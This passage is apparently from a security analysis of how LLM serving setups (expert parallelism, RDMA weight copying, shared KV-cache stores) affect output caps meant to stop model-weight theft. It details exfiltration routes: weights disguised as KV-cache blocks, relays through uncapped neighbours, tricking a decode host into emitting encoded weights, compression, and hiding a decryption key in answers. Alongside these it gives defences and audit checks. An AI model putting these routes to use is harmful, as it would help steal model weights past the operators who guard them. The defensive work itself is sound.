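How an operator divides the model also determines how much of it an attacker gets by compromising one host. Tensor parallelism over t accelerators leaves each with about 1/t of the weights. If all t accelerators are in one host, that host holds all the weights. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, has 1.6 trillion parameters and fits on one four-GPU host of a GB300 system, with 217 GB of weights on each GPU.

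Under expert parallelism, each host has a share of the experts and usually a full copy of the model's other parameters. The auditor can calculate the number of these other parameters from three published figures: the total number of parameters, the number active for each token, and the fraction of experts that a token uses.

parameters in experts = (total − active) / (1 − fraction of experts used)

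DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters and uses 8 of 256 experts per token, so its experts contain about 654 billion parameters (634 billion / 0.969). That is 97.5% of the model, which leaves only about 17 billion parameters outside the experts.

DeepSeek's own deployment ran prefill on 32 GPUs and decode on 320. In prefill, each GPU held eight experts per layer plus a duplicate of a busy one, so a host with eight GPUs held 27 to 30% of the model. In decode, each GPU held one expert per layer, so a host held about 3% of the experts, or 5 to 6% of the model once the other weights are included.

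A published figure for a related model supports the method. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB300 NVL72* (2026) reports that the 4-bit version of DeepSeek-R1, which has the same structure, takes about 40 GB per GPU when split 16 ways. An even split would take 21 GB. Each GPU's full copy of the other 17 billion parameters, at one byte each, accounts for most of the difference.

A newer design puts attention and the experts on different machines. *FastAFD* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents such a system, built for an NVL72 rack. The attention hosts have the KV caches and no experts, while one four-GPU host has all the experts and serves every attention host. This produces about as much traffic as ordinary expert parallelism, but all of it crosses between machines, because a token's experts are always on another machine.

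For Qwen3-235B, the formula gives 227 billion expert parameters out of 235 billion. With 16,000-token prompts, the fastest arrangement had 11 attention hosts for one expert host. An attacker who compromised an attention host would find users' KV caches and about 3% of the model. The other 97% would be on the expert host.

| Design | Share of the model on one host |
|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism within one host | 100% |
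| DeepSeek-V3 prefill, 4 hosts | 27–30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 decode, 40 hosts | 5–6% |
| Qwen3-235B with separate experts, attention host | 3% |
| Qwen3-235B with separate experts, expert host | 97% |

It is unclear how common separate expert hosts will become. *MegaScale-Infer* (2025), which made an early case for them, reported up to 1.9 times the throughput of conventional serving. Fu and colleagues compared them with a well-tuned expert-parallel system on the same rack and found a gain of at most 17%, with almost none for MiniMax-M2.5. NVIDIA nevertheless plans to run experts on dedicated accelerators alongside its next generation of racks.

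An operator who wants as few links as possible could run each copy of the model on a single host, which would eliminate expert traffic between hosts. Every host would then hold the complete weights, and throughput would be lower. Fu and colleagues found that spreading the experts over more of the rack raised vLLM's throughput by 22 to 114% compared with a single four-GPU host.

The shares in the table can change over time. Some experts receive far more tokens than others, so vLLM has a load balancer that periodically works out a better placement and moves expert weights between GPUs while the service is running. *AFORE* (2026) develops a similar method for systems with separate expert hosts. If the placement keeps changing, a host that starts with 3% of the experts will receive others over time, and an attacker who stayed on it could save them all.

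### Links that carry weights by design

Load balancing is one of several normal operations that send weights across the internal network. The most basic is start-up, when each vLLM worker loads its weights and then uses the remaining memory for KV caches (Gordić 2025, *Inside vLLM*). The weights often come from shared storage, which holds a complete copy. vLLM's *Loading Model Weights with InstantTensor* reports that loading DeepSeek-R1 onto eight H200 GPUs took 160 seconds with the standard loader and 15.3 seconds with a faster one, at 45 GB per second.

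A new server can also copy its weights from one that is already running. LMSYS's *Let Tensors Fly* (2025) describes how SGLang does this with a feature called R-Fork:

1. When a server starts, it registers the GPU memory that holds its weights with the RDMA adapter.
2. A new server sends it an ordinary web request and receives the memory addresses and the access keys.
3. The new server reads the weights directly from the running server's GPU memory.

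The running server's GPUs do no work for the copy and keep serving users. LMSYS wants every running server to be able to act as a source for new ones. NVIDIA offers a similar tool, ModelExpress, which copies DeepSeek-V4-Pro to a new server in under 10 seconds. Copying can be much faster within a rack, where Zhu and colleagues use a 64-byte handle to give one host access to another's GPU memory in about 10 milliseconds, then copy the whole model over NVLink in 0.32 seconds.

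These features save the operator minutes whenever a service has to expand or recover from a failure. They also let every serving host send the weights to other machines. Transfers the size of the model become part of normal traffic, so an alarm for unusually large transfers will either go off at every expansion or need an exception that an attacker could use. *ModelLess* (2026), a system for sharing GPUs among many models, checks that a source has complete and current weights before they are copied. This check protects against errors but doesn't establish whether the receiver should have the weights.

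Updates from training machines are the other large source of weight traffic. In reinforcement learning, inference machines generate answers, training machines use them to improve the model, and the inference machines then need the new weights before they generate more. This can happen after every training step. The usual method gathers the weights on a few training GPUs, which broadcast them to all the inference machines. LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026) reports that a broadcast of Kimi K2, Moonshot's one-trillion-parameter model, took 53 seconds. When every training GPU sent its own part directly over RDMA, the update took 7.2 seconds. vLLM (2026) achieved 7.5 seconds with the model in a 16-bit format, on 48 hosts.

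Machines that serve customers do not need an update every few minutes, so an operator could leave this path out of production and load new versions from storage. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether operators do this. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training and inference machines in separate pools that share a fast network, and one software library for both reinforcement learning and customer traffic. An auditor can start with the serving software's settings. SGLang, for example, can accept new weights from disk, from memory on the same host, or over the network.

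### One library for three kinds of traffic

The clearest evidence that one network can carry KV caches, expert traffic and weights is fabric-lib, an open-source RDMA library that the AI search company Perplexity developed and uses in production for all three. Its developers presented it at the MLSys conference in 2026.

Its developers wrote fabric-lib because existing libraries tied an operator to one make of network adapter. NVIDIA's ConnectX adapters normally deliver data in order, while Amazon's do not, so fabric-lib never relies on order. The sender writes directly into the receiver's memory and can attach a 32-bit number to each write. The receiver counts the writes that arrive with that number, and the transfer is complete when the count reaches the expected total. The library reached about 400 Gbps per GPU on both makes of adapter, combining several slower adapters where necessary.

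For KV caches, fabric-lib overlaps the transfer with prefill, as vLLM's push mode does. With Qwen3-235B and a 32,000-token prompt, each layer took 13.3 milliseconds to compute and its cache took 1.6 milliseconds to send, so the transfer fit within the computation time. The time to first token was 2.32 seconds, compared with 2.18 seconds when one machine ran both prefill and decoding. Licker and colleagues attribute most of the increase to an extra decoding step in their software.

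In a test of expert traffic on 64 H100 GPUs, DeepSeek-V3 generated 78 tokens per second with fabric-lib and 74 with DeepEP, DeepSeek's specialized library, at a batch size of 2. At a batch size of 32, it generated about 36 with either library.

Transferring updated Kimi K2 weights from 256 training GPUs to 128 inference GPUs took about 1.3 seconds. A controller first determines which training GPU will send which parameters to which inference GPU. At every update, the training GPUs write those parameters directly into the inference GPUs' memory. Because these writes are one-sided, the software on the inference machines takes no part in the transfer and is not notified of it.

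The network accounted for very little of the 1.3 seconds. In a recording of one 1.23-second update, the training GPUs spent 0.52 seconds reassembling parameters that they had stored in pieces and 0.36 seconds waiting for one another. Transfers that didn't overlap with other work, together with other small tasks, took only 0.04 seconds. The 128 inference GPUs held four copies of the model, so about 4 TB arrived during the update. Each GPU received about 31 GB, at an average of about half its adapter's maximum speed.

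A network that can handle KV caches and expert traffic can also move the weights. In all three cases, the adapter copies bytes from one registered area of memory to another. Limiting the size of individual transfers would not block the weights while letting the other traffic through. On ConnectX adapters, Licker and colleagues measured 378 Gbps for single writes of 32 MB and 370 Gbps for batches of writes of 64 KB, the typical size of a KV-cache page. An attacker who cut the weights into pieces of that size would lose about 2% in speed.

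The transfers leave no trace in a host's software, but an operator can log when the host registers memory and gives out the access keys. In a system that uses R-Fork, however, the weights are already registered on every server that can act as a source, and a single web request returns the keys.

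## Placing the shared stores that hold KV caches

Operators often keep a KV cache in memory or on disks outside the accelerators after the request that produced it has ended. The store that holds these caches doesn't need the model weights, but it accepts large writes from the machines that have them and may keep the data for days, so a store in the wrong place can make an output cap useless.

### Why operators keep caches

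A server can reuse a KV cache whenever a new prompt begins with the same tokens as an earlier one. This happens at every turn of a conversation and at every call a coding agent makes. Many users also share one system prompt, the standing instructions a developer puts before the user's text. *HBF Sucks?* (2026) explains that one model cannot use another model's caches.

Agents have made KV cache reuse normal. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) presents a coding benchmark with contexts of more than a million tokens and cache hit rates above 95%. If the rate counts tokens, a server without stored caches would have to process about 20 times as many tokens.

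*Gandalf* (Irawan, Du and colleagues, 2026) used two one-day records of requests from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to estimate how much KV cache other models would produce for the same requests. The estimates were 81 to 98 TB a day for Qwen3.5-27B and 199 to 240 TB a day for Kimi K3. At the busiest moment, the caches in active use came to 8.6 TB.

### From accelerator memory to shared pools

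Serving software can move a cache from the accelerator to the host's memory, then to local solid-state drives (SSDs), and then to storage that several hosts share. LMCache, an open-source package that works with vLLM, manages all these tiers, and SGLang and NVIDIA's Dynamo have similar components. The shared tier can be ordinary company storage. For example, Dell has benchmarked LMCache with its general-purpose file and object storage.

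*A Photonic-CXL Memory Appliance for Scalable KV Cache Management in LLM Inference* (Ding, Nishant and colleagues, 2026) measured how much faster a host can load a cache than recompute it. *Composable CXL Memory as a Kubernetes-Native Shared Memory for LLM Serving* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did the same for two pools that served two hosts. One pool, reached over RDMA, was Mooncake Store, which grew out of Moonshot's serving system. The other used Compute Express Link (CXL), a standard that lets a processor address memory in a separate box as if it were its own.

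| Where the cache is | Speed compared with recomputing | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Host memory | 1.5 to 100 times | that host |
| Local SSD | 0.4 to 9.7 times | that host |
| Mooncake Store over RDMA | 3.5 to 9.1 times | every host in the pool |
| CXL memory | 5.5 to 36.6 times | every host attached to the shared region |

The figures for host memory and SSDs come from large data-center GPUs. Those for the two pools come from small L4 GPUs, which recompute caches slowly and so make any stored cache look better. Loading a cache from an SSD is sometimes slower than recomputing it, as it was with an 8-billion-parameter model and prompts under 20,000 tokens.

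The last column matters most for the output cap. A cache in a host's own memory or drives gives other machines nothing new to read, while a pool connects every host that uses it to all the others.

Singh (2026), in *Benchmarking tiered KV cache offloading on H100 GPUs in OpenShift AI 3.5*, reports that tiered storage on Red Hat's platform raised throughput 5.8-fold and cut the time to first token from 60 to 10 seconds with long prompts. A wait of 60 seconds suggests that requests were queuing, so an operator with spare capacity should expect a smaller gain.

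### One prefix in Mooncake Store

Take the earlier example of a 32,000-token session with Qwen3-235B and its 6.2 GB cache. With vLLM and Mooncake Store, the cache goes through these steps:

1. The serving software names each block of the cache with a hash, a short code computed from the tokens. The same text therefore gets the same name on every host.
2. The host sends the name and size to a coordinating program, the master. The master reserves space in the memory of one or more machines and returns the locations.
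3. The host writes the data directly into that memory over RDMA and tells the master when the block is complete. From then on, the block cannot change until the store removes it.
4. On the next turn, the session may go to a different host, which computes the same names and asks the master for them. The master returns the locations and protects the blocks from deletion for five seconds.
5. The new host reads the blocks over RDMA and runs prefill only on the new tokens.

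Over a 400 Gbps adapter, the 6.2 GB takes about 0.12 seconds to arrive, compared with about 1.5 seconds to compute it again.

When the pool is 95% full, the master discards about 5% of the objects, starting with those that no host has used recently. The operator can also have the store copy every write to a shared file system. As of March 2026, Mooncake had no way to evict files from that copy and set no default limit on its size.

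The data never passes through the master, so an auditor who monitors the master sees names and sizes but no contents. There may also be no separate storage machine to inspect, because the client software can run inside the vLLM process and lend part of the host's memory to the pool. The store then consists of the inference hosts and any other machine that joins.

### Cloud services and CXL pools

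*PolarKV* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a store that Alibaba Cloud sells as a separate service. The service divides its data into shards and gives each virtual machine both the memory and the disk volume for the same shards, so moving old caches to disk uses little of the scarce and expensive bandwidth between machines. PolarKV cut the time to first token by up to 80%. If a cache is missing or the service fails, the customer's host recomputes the cache.

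A customer connects by installing a small client library and entering the service's address, without changing vLLM or SGLang. An engineer who only wants faster answers could therefore open a large path out of the protected machines with one configuration change, unless the network blocks the connection.

Fan and colleagues tested a CXL system in which two hosts share a 512 GiB (about 550 GB) region of memory in a Seagate appliance. Both hosts read and write it with ordinary processor instructions. A directory inside the region records which blocks are present, so the hosts need no master node to coordinate them. When a host reused the cache that the other had written for a 32,000-token prefix, the first token took 0.32 seconds, compared with 11.8 seconds when the host recomputed the cache. This was a feasibility study with one session at a time and no way to evict old blocks. *SAC* (Ma, Ma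 and colleagues, 2026) used a larger pool of 2 TB, behind a switch that can connect up to eight servers.

Counters on the ordinary network don't record CXL traffic, just as they don't record NVLink traffic. At the 27 GB per second that Fan and colleagues measured, a host could read half of a 1 TB model from the shared region in about 20 seconds. A separate program, the fabric manager, assigns regions to any of the hosts cabled to the appliance, so an auditor has to check both the cables and who can send commands to the fabric manager.

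### How a store could hold stolen weights

An attacker can disguise pieces of the weights as KV cache in a store, as on a direct link, by giving each piece a name that looks like a hash. The store cannot detect this, because checking that a block contains the right keys and values requires the model. The pieces stay in the store until another machine reads them, so the attacker doesn't need to control the sending and receiving machines at the same time.

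A stolen copy would be easy to miss in the store, because 1 TB would be only 0.4 to 1.2% of a day's KV cache for the Claude Code records. The pieces could also stay there for a long time. Irawan and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V4.1 keeps caches in persistent storage for at least 72 hours. If a store discards the least recently used data first, an attacker can keep the pieces there longer by reading them occasionally.

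Storage systems often have connections that inference hosts lack. An operator may replicate them to a second site, back them up every night, or let the vendor log in for maintenance. Any of these routes could carry the weights past the cap, and a scheduled backup would do so without further work by the attacker. A KV-cache store needs neither backups nor remote replicas, since the hosts can recompute whatever it loses.

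Drives can also leave the building when they wear out. Irawan and colleagues estimate that such a workload can use up the rated life of a 30 TB enterprise SSD in less than a year, and that of a 2 TB drive in days. An operator who returns worn drives to the manufacturer may be shipping out terabytes of readable data.

The paper's system, Gandalf, makes drives last 7.3 times longer on average. It prioritizes keeping full-attention caches on the SSD, which later turns keep reusing, over linear-attention states, which are typically useful for only one more turn. Fewer writes would also make stolen weights easier to spot. If writes fell by a factor of 7.3, 1 TB would be 3 to 9% of a day's total.

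A badly placed store also gives attackers a way in. vuln.today lists a critical October 2026 flaw in LMCache's distributed mode that lets an attacker run code without logging in. Red Hat's *RHSB-2025-001 vLLM Distributed KV cache features* (2025), a bulletin on an earlier flaw in vLLM's cache transfer, cites vLLM's rule that traffic between hosts belongs on a dedicated, isolated network. A store on the company's general storage network breaks that rule.

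### Checking the contents

An isolated server with a log of all prompts and answers can look for blocks that don't belong in the store. It computes the block names that the logged tokens should produce and flags every block whose name isn't among them. With vLLM, it must use the same hash seed as the hosts, or none of the names will match.

An attacker can defeat this check by storing weights under the names of real prompts, so the server also has to recompute a sample of blocks and compare the contents. The comparison cannot be exact, because GPUs round slightly differently. Fan and colleagues ran ten prompts with and without the shared store and got different answers for four of them, which they attribute to rounding.

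A check that ignored the last bit of every 16-bit number would leave a sixteenth of the cache free for hidden data. At 81 TB a day, that is about 5 TB a day, enough for five copies of a 1 TB model. A statistical test might catch an attacker who altered that many bits. Putting the store in the right place is safer, because it doesn't depend on recognizing the weights.

### Choosing where to put the store

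A store that accepts uncapped writes from weight-holding machines belongs behind the same cap as those machines. The operator has four main choices:

| Placement | Exit it creates | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| No shared store | None | Recomputing caches when a session changes hosts |
| Inside the zone, for one model | None, if it has no outside connections | Separate storage for each model |
| Inside the zone, for several models | Any host that uses the store and is not behind the cap | The cap must cover the hosts of every model |
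| Managed service outside | The provider's machines and all their connections | The operator loses control of the data |

Operators can often do without a shared store if they send each session back to the host that served it last. In Fan and colleagues' tests, reusing caches from the GPU's own memory was 1.15 to 1.7 times faster than reusing them from the CXL pool. The 8.6 TB of active caches in the Claude Code records would fit in the memory of five hosts with 2 TB each, if those hosts needed little memory for anything else. This approach works less well when a host fails or becomes overloaded and its sessions have to move. An operator should measure how often sessions have to move before building a pool.

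If sessions move often, the best choice is a store that serves one model and sits inside that model's zone. Copying weights into this store brings an attacker no closer to getting them out of the zone. Sharing the store among several models only evens out hardware use. It adds no cache hits, because the models can't use one another's caches, and it may let the hosts of a cheap, lightly protected model read what the hosts of the most valuable model have written.

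A managed service outside the zone is incompatible with a plain output cap, because writing 81 TB a day would use 810 times an allowance of 100 GB. The operator could instead place an encryption device at the boundary, out of the attacker's reach, and keep the keys inside it. Anything in the service, including stolen weights, would then be unreadable except through the device. The device would also have to replace the block names, since an attacker could otherwise encode weights in them. Some information could still leak through the size and timing of writes. A store that serves a second site is harder to protect this way, because the other site needs the keys too.

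### Recovering prompts from caches

Stored caches also expose what users typed. Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Shadow in the Cache*, reconstructed prompts one token at a time from a copy of the cache and the model's weights. Their program runs the model on likely candidates for the next token and compares the resulting keys or values with the stolen ones. The correct token usually gives a much closer match than the others. With thresholds tuned to each model, the program recovered prompts almost perfectly on five open-weight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, and the cache of any single layer was enough.

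The attack failed when it used a different model's weights. Against a fine-tuned model, it still recovered much of the text from the first layer using the public base model's weights, but little from the middle layers. Someone who can read a secret model's cache store but doesn't have its weights therefore can't use this attack yet. If the weights leak later, that person can use them to read every cache they have saved.

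Users may also be able to spy on one another without access to the store. *CachePrune* (2026) describes attackers who submit a guess at another user's prompt and check whether the answer starts sooner, which would mean that the prompt was already cached. Luo and colleagues doubt that this is practical, because the attacker has to guess a whole block of typically 16 tokens. Their objection holds for arbitrary text, but an attacker who knows everything in a standard form except one name has far fewer possibilities to try. Limiting reuse to each user's own session prevents the attack but loses many cache hits.

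According to Luo and colleagues, servers almost always store and send KV caches unencrypted, because full encryption would slow the servers too much. Their alternative, KV-Cloak, scrambles each block with secret matrices and a random reordering, and usually adds less than 1% to response times. It hides prompts from someone who reads the store, but a compromised host can still write model weights to the store. Encrypting the drives helps only when someone physically takes a drive.

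Deletion needs a separate check because, when Mooncake Store removes or evicts an object, the master marks it as deleted without contacting the machine that holds the data. The bytes can stay in memory until something else overwrites them. An operator who promises users that their data will be gone after a certain time also has to erase the copies on the shared file system and in any snapshots.

### Signs of a badly placed store

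An auditor should look for these warning signs:

- A storage machine has a second network adapter, for example on the office or management network. Mooncake's master listens on every network interface by default, so it would accept requests there too.
- A replication, backup or snapshot job copies the store to another site or a cloud account.
- Machines outside the zone belong to the pool. The master can list the addresses of machines that contribute memory, but this list leaves out those that only read, so the auditor also needs network records.
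- Hosts outside the zone can open the shared file system that contains the persistent copy.
- A CXL appliance has a cable to a host outside the zone.
- The storage vendor can log in remotely, or the equipment sends diagnostic data to the vendor.
- The store contains much more data than the logged tokens, multiplied by the cache size per token and the number of replicas, can explain.
- Caches have no expiry time, or worn drives leave the site intact.

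## Testing whether fast internal links defeat an output cap

Fast links between serving machines do not defeat an output cap if the operator enforces the cap at the boundary of the weight-holding zone and every link ends inside that zone. They do defeat a cap that the operator sets separately on each host. A single fast link out of the zone can cut the time needed to steal a 1 TB model from days to seconds.

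### How long 1 TB takes to move

A transfer takes at least as long as the size of the data divided by the speed of the link. Link speeds are usually given in bits per second, and 1 TB is 8,000 gigabits. The table compares the earlier cap of 100 GB a day with three uncapped routes: the KV-cache traffic of one server running MiniMax-M2.5, a single 400 Gbps adapter, and a host with eight such adapters.

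| Route | Calculation | Least time for 1 TB | Speed relative to the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output cap of 100 GB a day | 1,000 GB / 100 GB per day | 10 days | 1 |
| KV-cache traffic at 60 Gbps | 8,000 / 60 | 133 seconds | 6,500 |
| One 400 Gbps adapter | 8,000 / 400 | 20 seconds | 43,000 |
| Eight 400 Gbps adapters | 8,000 / 3,200 | 2.5 seconds | 346,000 |

Even the spare capacity of an adapter that carries 60 Gbps of KV cache is enough to move the model in 24 seconds.

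### Why a cap on each host fails

Suppose the operator caps all the data each host sends, including traffic to other hosts. With a cap of 100 GB a day, the MiniMax-M2.5 server would reach its limit in 13 seconds. To keep the service running, the operator would have to raise the cap to at least 60 Gbps, which is fast enough to send out the weights in 133 seconds. At that rate, the server legitimately sends 648 TB a day, hundreds of times the size of the model, so the premise that legitimate output is small compared with the weights is false for a single prefill host.

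The operator could instead cap only each host's connection to the outside and leave the internal links alone. An attacker can then relay the weights through a neighboring machine with a weaker exit:

1. The attacker takes control of a serving host whose outside connection is capped at 100 GB a day.
2. The host sends the weights over an internal link to a neighbor, such as a server that collects logs.
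3. The neighbor sends them out over its own 10 Gbps connection, which nobody capped because the machine was never meant to hold weights.

The last step takes 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes.

In disaggregated serving, an attacker may be able to relay weights through a neighboring server without controlling it. A compromised prefill host could encode a piece of the weights as text, run prefill on an instruction to repeat that text, and pass the resulting KV cache to the decode host as if it belonged to a request the attacker had sent as a customer. An uncompromised decode host would then generate the encoded text and send it to the attacker. Rinberg and colleagues propose rerunning requests on an isolated server, which should expose this trick because the logged prompt would not lead to the answer that was sent.

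The attacker can also take a small part of the model from each of many hosts. In an example from Rinberg and colleagues, 10,000 servers are compromised, so each has to leak only 100 MB of a 1 TB model. If every server has its own cap of 100 GB a day, the theft takes 86 seconds. To make it take 10 days, the operator would have to limit each server to 10 MB a day, or about 5 million tokens. A decode host in LMSYS's H100 deployment generated that many in less than four minutes.

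*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) recommends a strict limit of about 1 MB per second between inference nodes. The limit is meant to let a developer prove that it is using its chips to serve customers rather than to train new models, which requires far more communication. In the paper's tests on two nodes with two GPUs each, training sent about 2 GB per second between the nodes, while text generation averaged about 10 KB per second.

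Sarbakysh and Moskvin set their limit assuming that a node can answer requests on its own. Their text-generation test ran all of Llama 2 70B on one node, and they acknowledge that they did not account for KV caching or test production-scale serving. Loading the model exceeded the limit even in their own tests, and a MiniMax-M2.5 prefill server would exceed it by a factor of 7,500.

The design suits a node that holds a complete copy of the model and does both prefill and decode. Such a node is a small zone of its own, and the limit on traffic between nodes caps what crosses its boundary. At 1 MB per second, 1 TB takes 11.6 days to leave.

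Monitoring internal links cannot replace a limit. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's prototype measured traffic every 15 seconds, and a host with eight adapters could send out the whole model between two measurements. A counter of total bytes would record the transfer only after it finished.

### What crosses the boundary of the zone

The narrow-output premise is about the data that has to leave the zone as a whole. For the 10,000-token contract from the first example, Qwen3-235B produces 1.9 GB of KV cache, which moves from a prefill host to a decode host. On DeepSeek-V3, the expert traffic for the contract and its 500-token summary would be as much as 105 GB. In both cases, the summary that leaves the zone for the user is about 1 kilobyte.

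An attacker can copy the weights to every machine in the zone, but they still have to cross the boundary to get out, so the least time for a theft over the network is:

least time = size of the weights / sum of the limits on all links that leave the zone

The speed of the internal links doesn't appear in this formula, but the sum has to include every link that crosses the boundary. If answers leave through a connection capped at 100 GB a day and someone overlooks a 1 Gbps management port, the minimum time to move the weights out falls from 10 days to 2.2 hours. Rinberg and colleagues also list backups, logs and development machines as routes by which weights could leave.

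The cap also has to apply to the zone's total output. If the operator allows each of ten gateways 100 GB a day, the zone can send out 1 TB a day, and an attacker who controls the serving hosts can split the weights across all ten gateways.

Greenblatt's original proposal, a Redwood Research post, already applies the cap this way, limiting total uploads from a data center with a single entrance for its cables. The post doesn't discuss the links between the machines inside, but in the comments Greenblatt briefly describes many inference machines on a local network, with one very simple device as their only connection to the outside. The device would have no operating system and would accept only a few kinds of request. Greenblatt calls such isolation promising but "orthogonal" to upload limits, because its purpose is to make the machines harder to attack. It would also give the operator a single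 place to enforce the cap.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard from March 2026, addresses internal traffic more directly. It sets out protections against the most capable state attackers, with input from security staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies. Machines that need direct access to the weights belong in a "Weight Enclave", and hardware limits how much data can leave it. Systems that exchange large volumes of data with those machines can also go inside the enclave, so that their traffic doesn't count toward the limit.

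The draft also assumes that output is narrow, and calls for other controls where it is not. It gives no figure for the output limit and lists the right threshold as an open question. The assumption is easier to meet in the draft's main use case, a company whose models do research internally, than in a service with millions of users.

### Separate zones and nested caps

Thiergart and colleagues confine each enclave to one facility and forbid direct network links between enclaves, so that several small enclaves can't merge into a large one. Anything too large for the cap has to travel on encrypted physical media.

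In the earlier example of ten sites, each with a copy of the model and a cap of 100 GB a day, an attacker had to break into all ten to steal the model in one day. If the operator joins the sites with uncapped links, breaking into one is enough, because the attacker can spread from there to the other nine and use all ten exits.

Placing one capped zone inside another avoids this problem. Greenblatt suggests building an intermediate data center, for researchers who use the model heavily, next to the inner center that holds the weights. Both centers would restrict uploads, and the inner center's restrictions would cover uploads to the intermediate center as well as to the outside world. In the comments, Greenblatt acknowledges that someone could still steal the weights by copying them to the intermediate center. That would be less bad than copying them to an arbitrary destination, because the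 developer controls the GPUs in the intermediate center and could limit their number or the links between them.

*Text compression can help secure model weights* (2026) extends the idea to a series of tiers, with the most capable model and the strictest cap at the center. An attacker can forward each piece of the weights as soon as it arrives, so the strictest cap determines how long the theft takes, and the delays from the other caps don't add to it. The other tiers still give defenders more places to notice the theft and require the attacker to compromise more machines.

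### The cost of a larger zone

Keeping every uncapped link inside the zone can make the zone very large. It has to include the prefill and decode hosts, any shared KV-cache store, and every other machine connected to them by an uncapped link. These machines all run software that could have flaws, and people have to maintain them.

The chance that at least one machine in the zone is compromised rises quickly with the number of machines. If each has a 0.1% chance of being compromised in a year, independently of the others, the chance is 9.5% with 100 machines and 63% with 1,000. Machines in a cluster usually share software and administrators, so their risks are not independent. The chance that at least one is compromised may therefore be lower than this calculation suggests, but a flaw in shared software lets an attacker take over many machines at once.

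One compromised machine can expose the others through the internal links. A log collector that holds no weights may be able to reach a serving host that does, or receive weights from a host that the attacker controls. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want the enclave to contain as little software as possible, all of it tested and signed by the organization. This conflicts with their advice to move systems that need a lot of data into the enclave, so an operator has to weigh the two recommendations for each system.

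A larger zone also sends out more answers, so it needs a higher cap. At full speed, the H100 decode host that generates 22,300 tokens per second sends 3.9 GB of uncompressed tokens a day. A cap of 100 GB a day is enough for about 26 such hosts. A zone with 260 of them would need a cap of about 1 TB a day, and a thief could then steal the weights in one day. The operator can avoid this by dividing the hosts into separate zones.

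Images and video use more of the cap than text does. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) estimates that a user who generates 10 pages of text a day receives 240,000 bits. Adding one image, 30 minutes of audio and 30 minutes of video makes the total about 38,500 times larger. The paper proposes physically separating the language model's servers from the machines that assemble and send the final output. The language model can then send a short text description to a separate image or video generator, and only that text has to fit under the language model's cap. This does not work for a model that generates the images or video itself.

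### Why splitting the weights gives little protection

When the operator spreads a model over many hosts, an attacker who compromises one host finds only part of the model, about 5 to 6% in DeepSeek's decode deployment. But the attacker may be able to fetch the rest from the other hosts. At one byte per parameter, the other 94 to 95% of DeepSeek-V3 is about 634 GB, which one 400 Gbps adapter could receive in 13 seconds.

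How easily the attacker can fetch it depends on which memory the other hosts have registered for RDMA. With SGLang's R-Fork, this memory includes the weights, so one web request is enough. If a system registers only KV-cache memory, the attacker would have to take control of the other hosts. That is probably not much harder than compromising the first one if they all run the same software.

Splitting the weights helps against someone who physically steals one server, or who compromises one host and can't reach the others. It doesn't reduce the amount of data that must cross the boundary, so it adds no time to the 10 days.

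Greenblatt suggested another way to make partial copies less useful. The operator can regularly reorder a model's neurons without changing what the model computes, so pieces taken at different times no longer fit together. Brown and colleagues tested a related method, which rotates the matrices used in attention. They found that an attacker could largely undo the rotation with a standard matrix decomposition and brief training to fit a layer into a smaller model. Recovering the whole model this way seemed much harder.

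Fast internal links let an attacker gather all the parts from one copy of the model within seconds, before the next reordering, and save them on a drive inside the zone. The saved copy no longer changes, so the attacker can send it out at whatever speed the cap allows.

Hardware could make splitting more effective. Thiergart and colleagues call for accelerators that block the host from reading their memory, run only signed code, and encrypt data on the links between them. Taking over a host's operating system would then not be enough to read even the local share of the weights. Encrypting the links alone would stop someone who tapped a cable but not an attacker who controlled the accelerator at one end. According to the draft, current commercial accelerators do not yet meet these requirements. For example, the memory protection on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depends on a secure mode of the host's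 processor. An attacker might also combine several approved operations to leak data.

### Compressed weights and small secrets

The 10-day figure assumes the attacker sends all 1 TB. Brown and colleagues showed that an attacker willing to repair a damaged model afterwards can send much less. They compressed Qwen2-1.5B, a small open-weight model, from 16 bits to 1.15 bits per parameter, then trained the result on one billion tokens. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%.

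If a model with one trillion parameters compressed equally well, it would take 144 GB, and copying it out under a cap of 100 GB a day would take 1.4 days. Nobody has shown this for a model of that size. The larger Qwen2-7B's score fell from 70.5% to 61.2% even at 2.26 bits per parameter, although Brown and colleagues used far less training to repair the compressed model. They also found that compression distorted the weights of larger models less, so the trillion-parameter case is plausible.

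The operator can compress its outputs too. *Text compression can help secure model weights* reports that a language model adapted to the subject of a conversation can losslessly compress chatbot answers to about 9% of their size as plain text. At about four characters per token, 50 billion tokens a day would then fit into 18 GB instead of 100 GB. A 1 TB model would take 56 days to steal. A 144 GB version would take 8 days, so when both sides compress, the theft takes roughly as long as in the original calculation.

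No practical output cap protects a secret as small as an encryption key. Rinberg and colleagues describe an attacker who copies an encrypted backup of the weights and then needs to steal only the small key that decrypts it from the main development server. If the serving machines can also read the key, an attacker who controls them can hide it in the answers. A typical key is 256 bits, less than a sentence of text. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) presents a method that continuously checks answers for hidden data. In tests of 250 answers each, the method missed some attacks that sent only a few hundredths of a bit per token. At 0.03 bits per token, a key would fit into about 17 answers of 500 tokens each.

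The same rate would be nearly useless for stealing the weights directly. Even if an attacker hid data in all 50 billion tokens a day, sending 1 TB would take more than 14 years. An encrypted copy of the weights outside the zone is therefore safe only if the serving machines can't read its key. This applies to backups and to the encrypted media that Thiergart and colleagues allow between enclaves.

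### When the premise survives, weakens or fails

The narrow-output premise holds when every uncapped link ends inside the zone, one cap covers everything that leaves, and the model's legitimate output over its useful life is small compared with its weights. The premise weakens as the output grows or the weights become easier to compress. Greenblatt later called the proposal "somewhat less compelling" because developers had turned to smaller models, though hidden reasoning that never leaves the servers partly offsets this effect. The protection fails when data can leave by a route the cap does not cover, or when the attacker needs only a key.

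| Situation | Least time to obtain the 1 TB model | Premise |
|---|---|---|
| All uncapped links end inside the zone, total output capped at 100 GB a day | 10 days | Survives |
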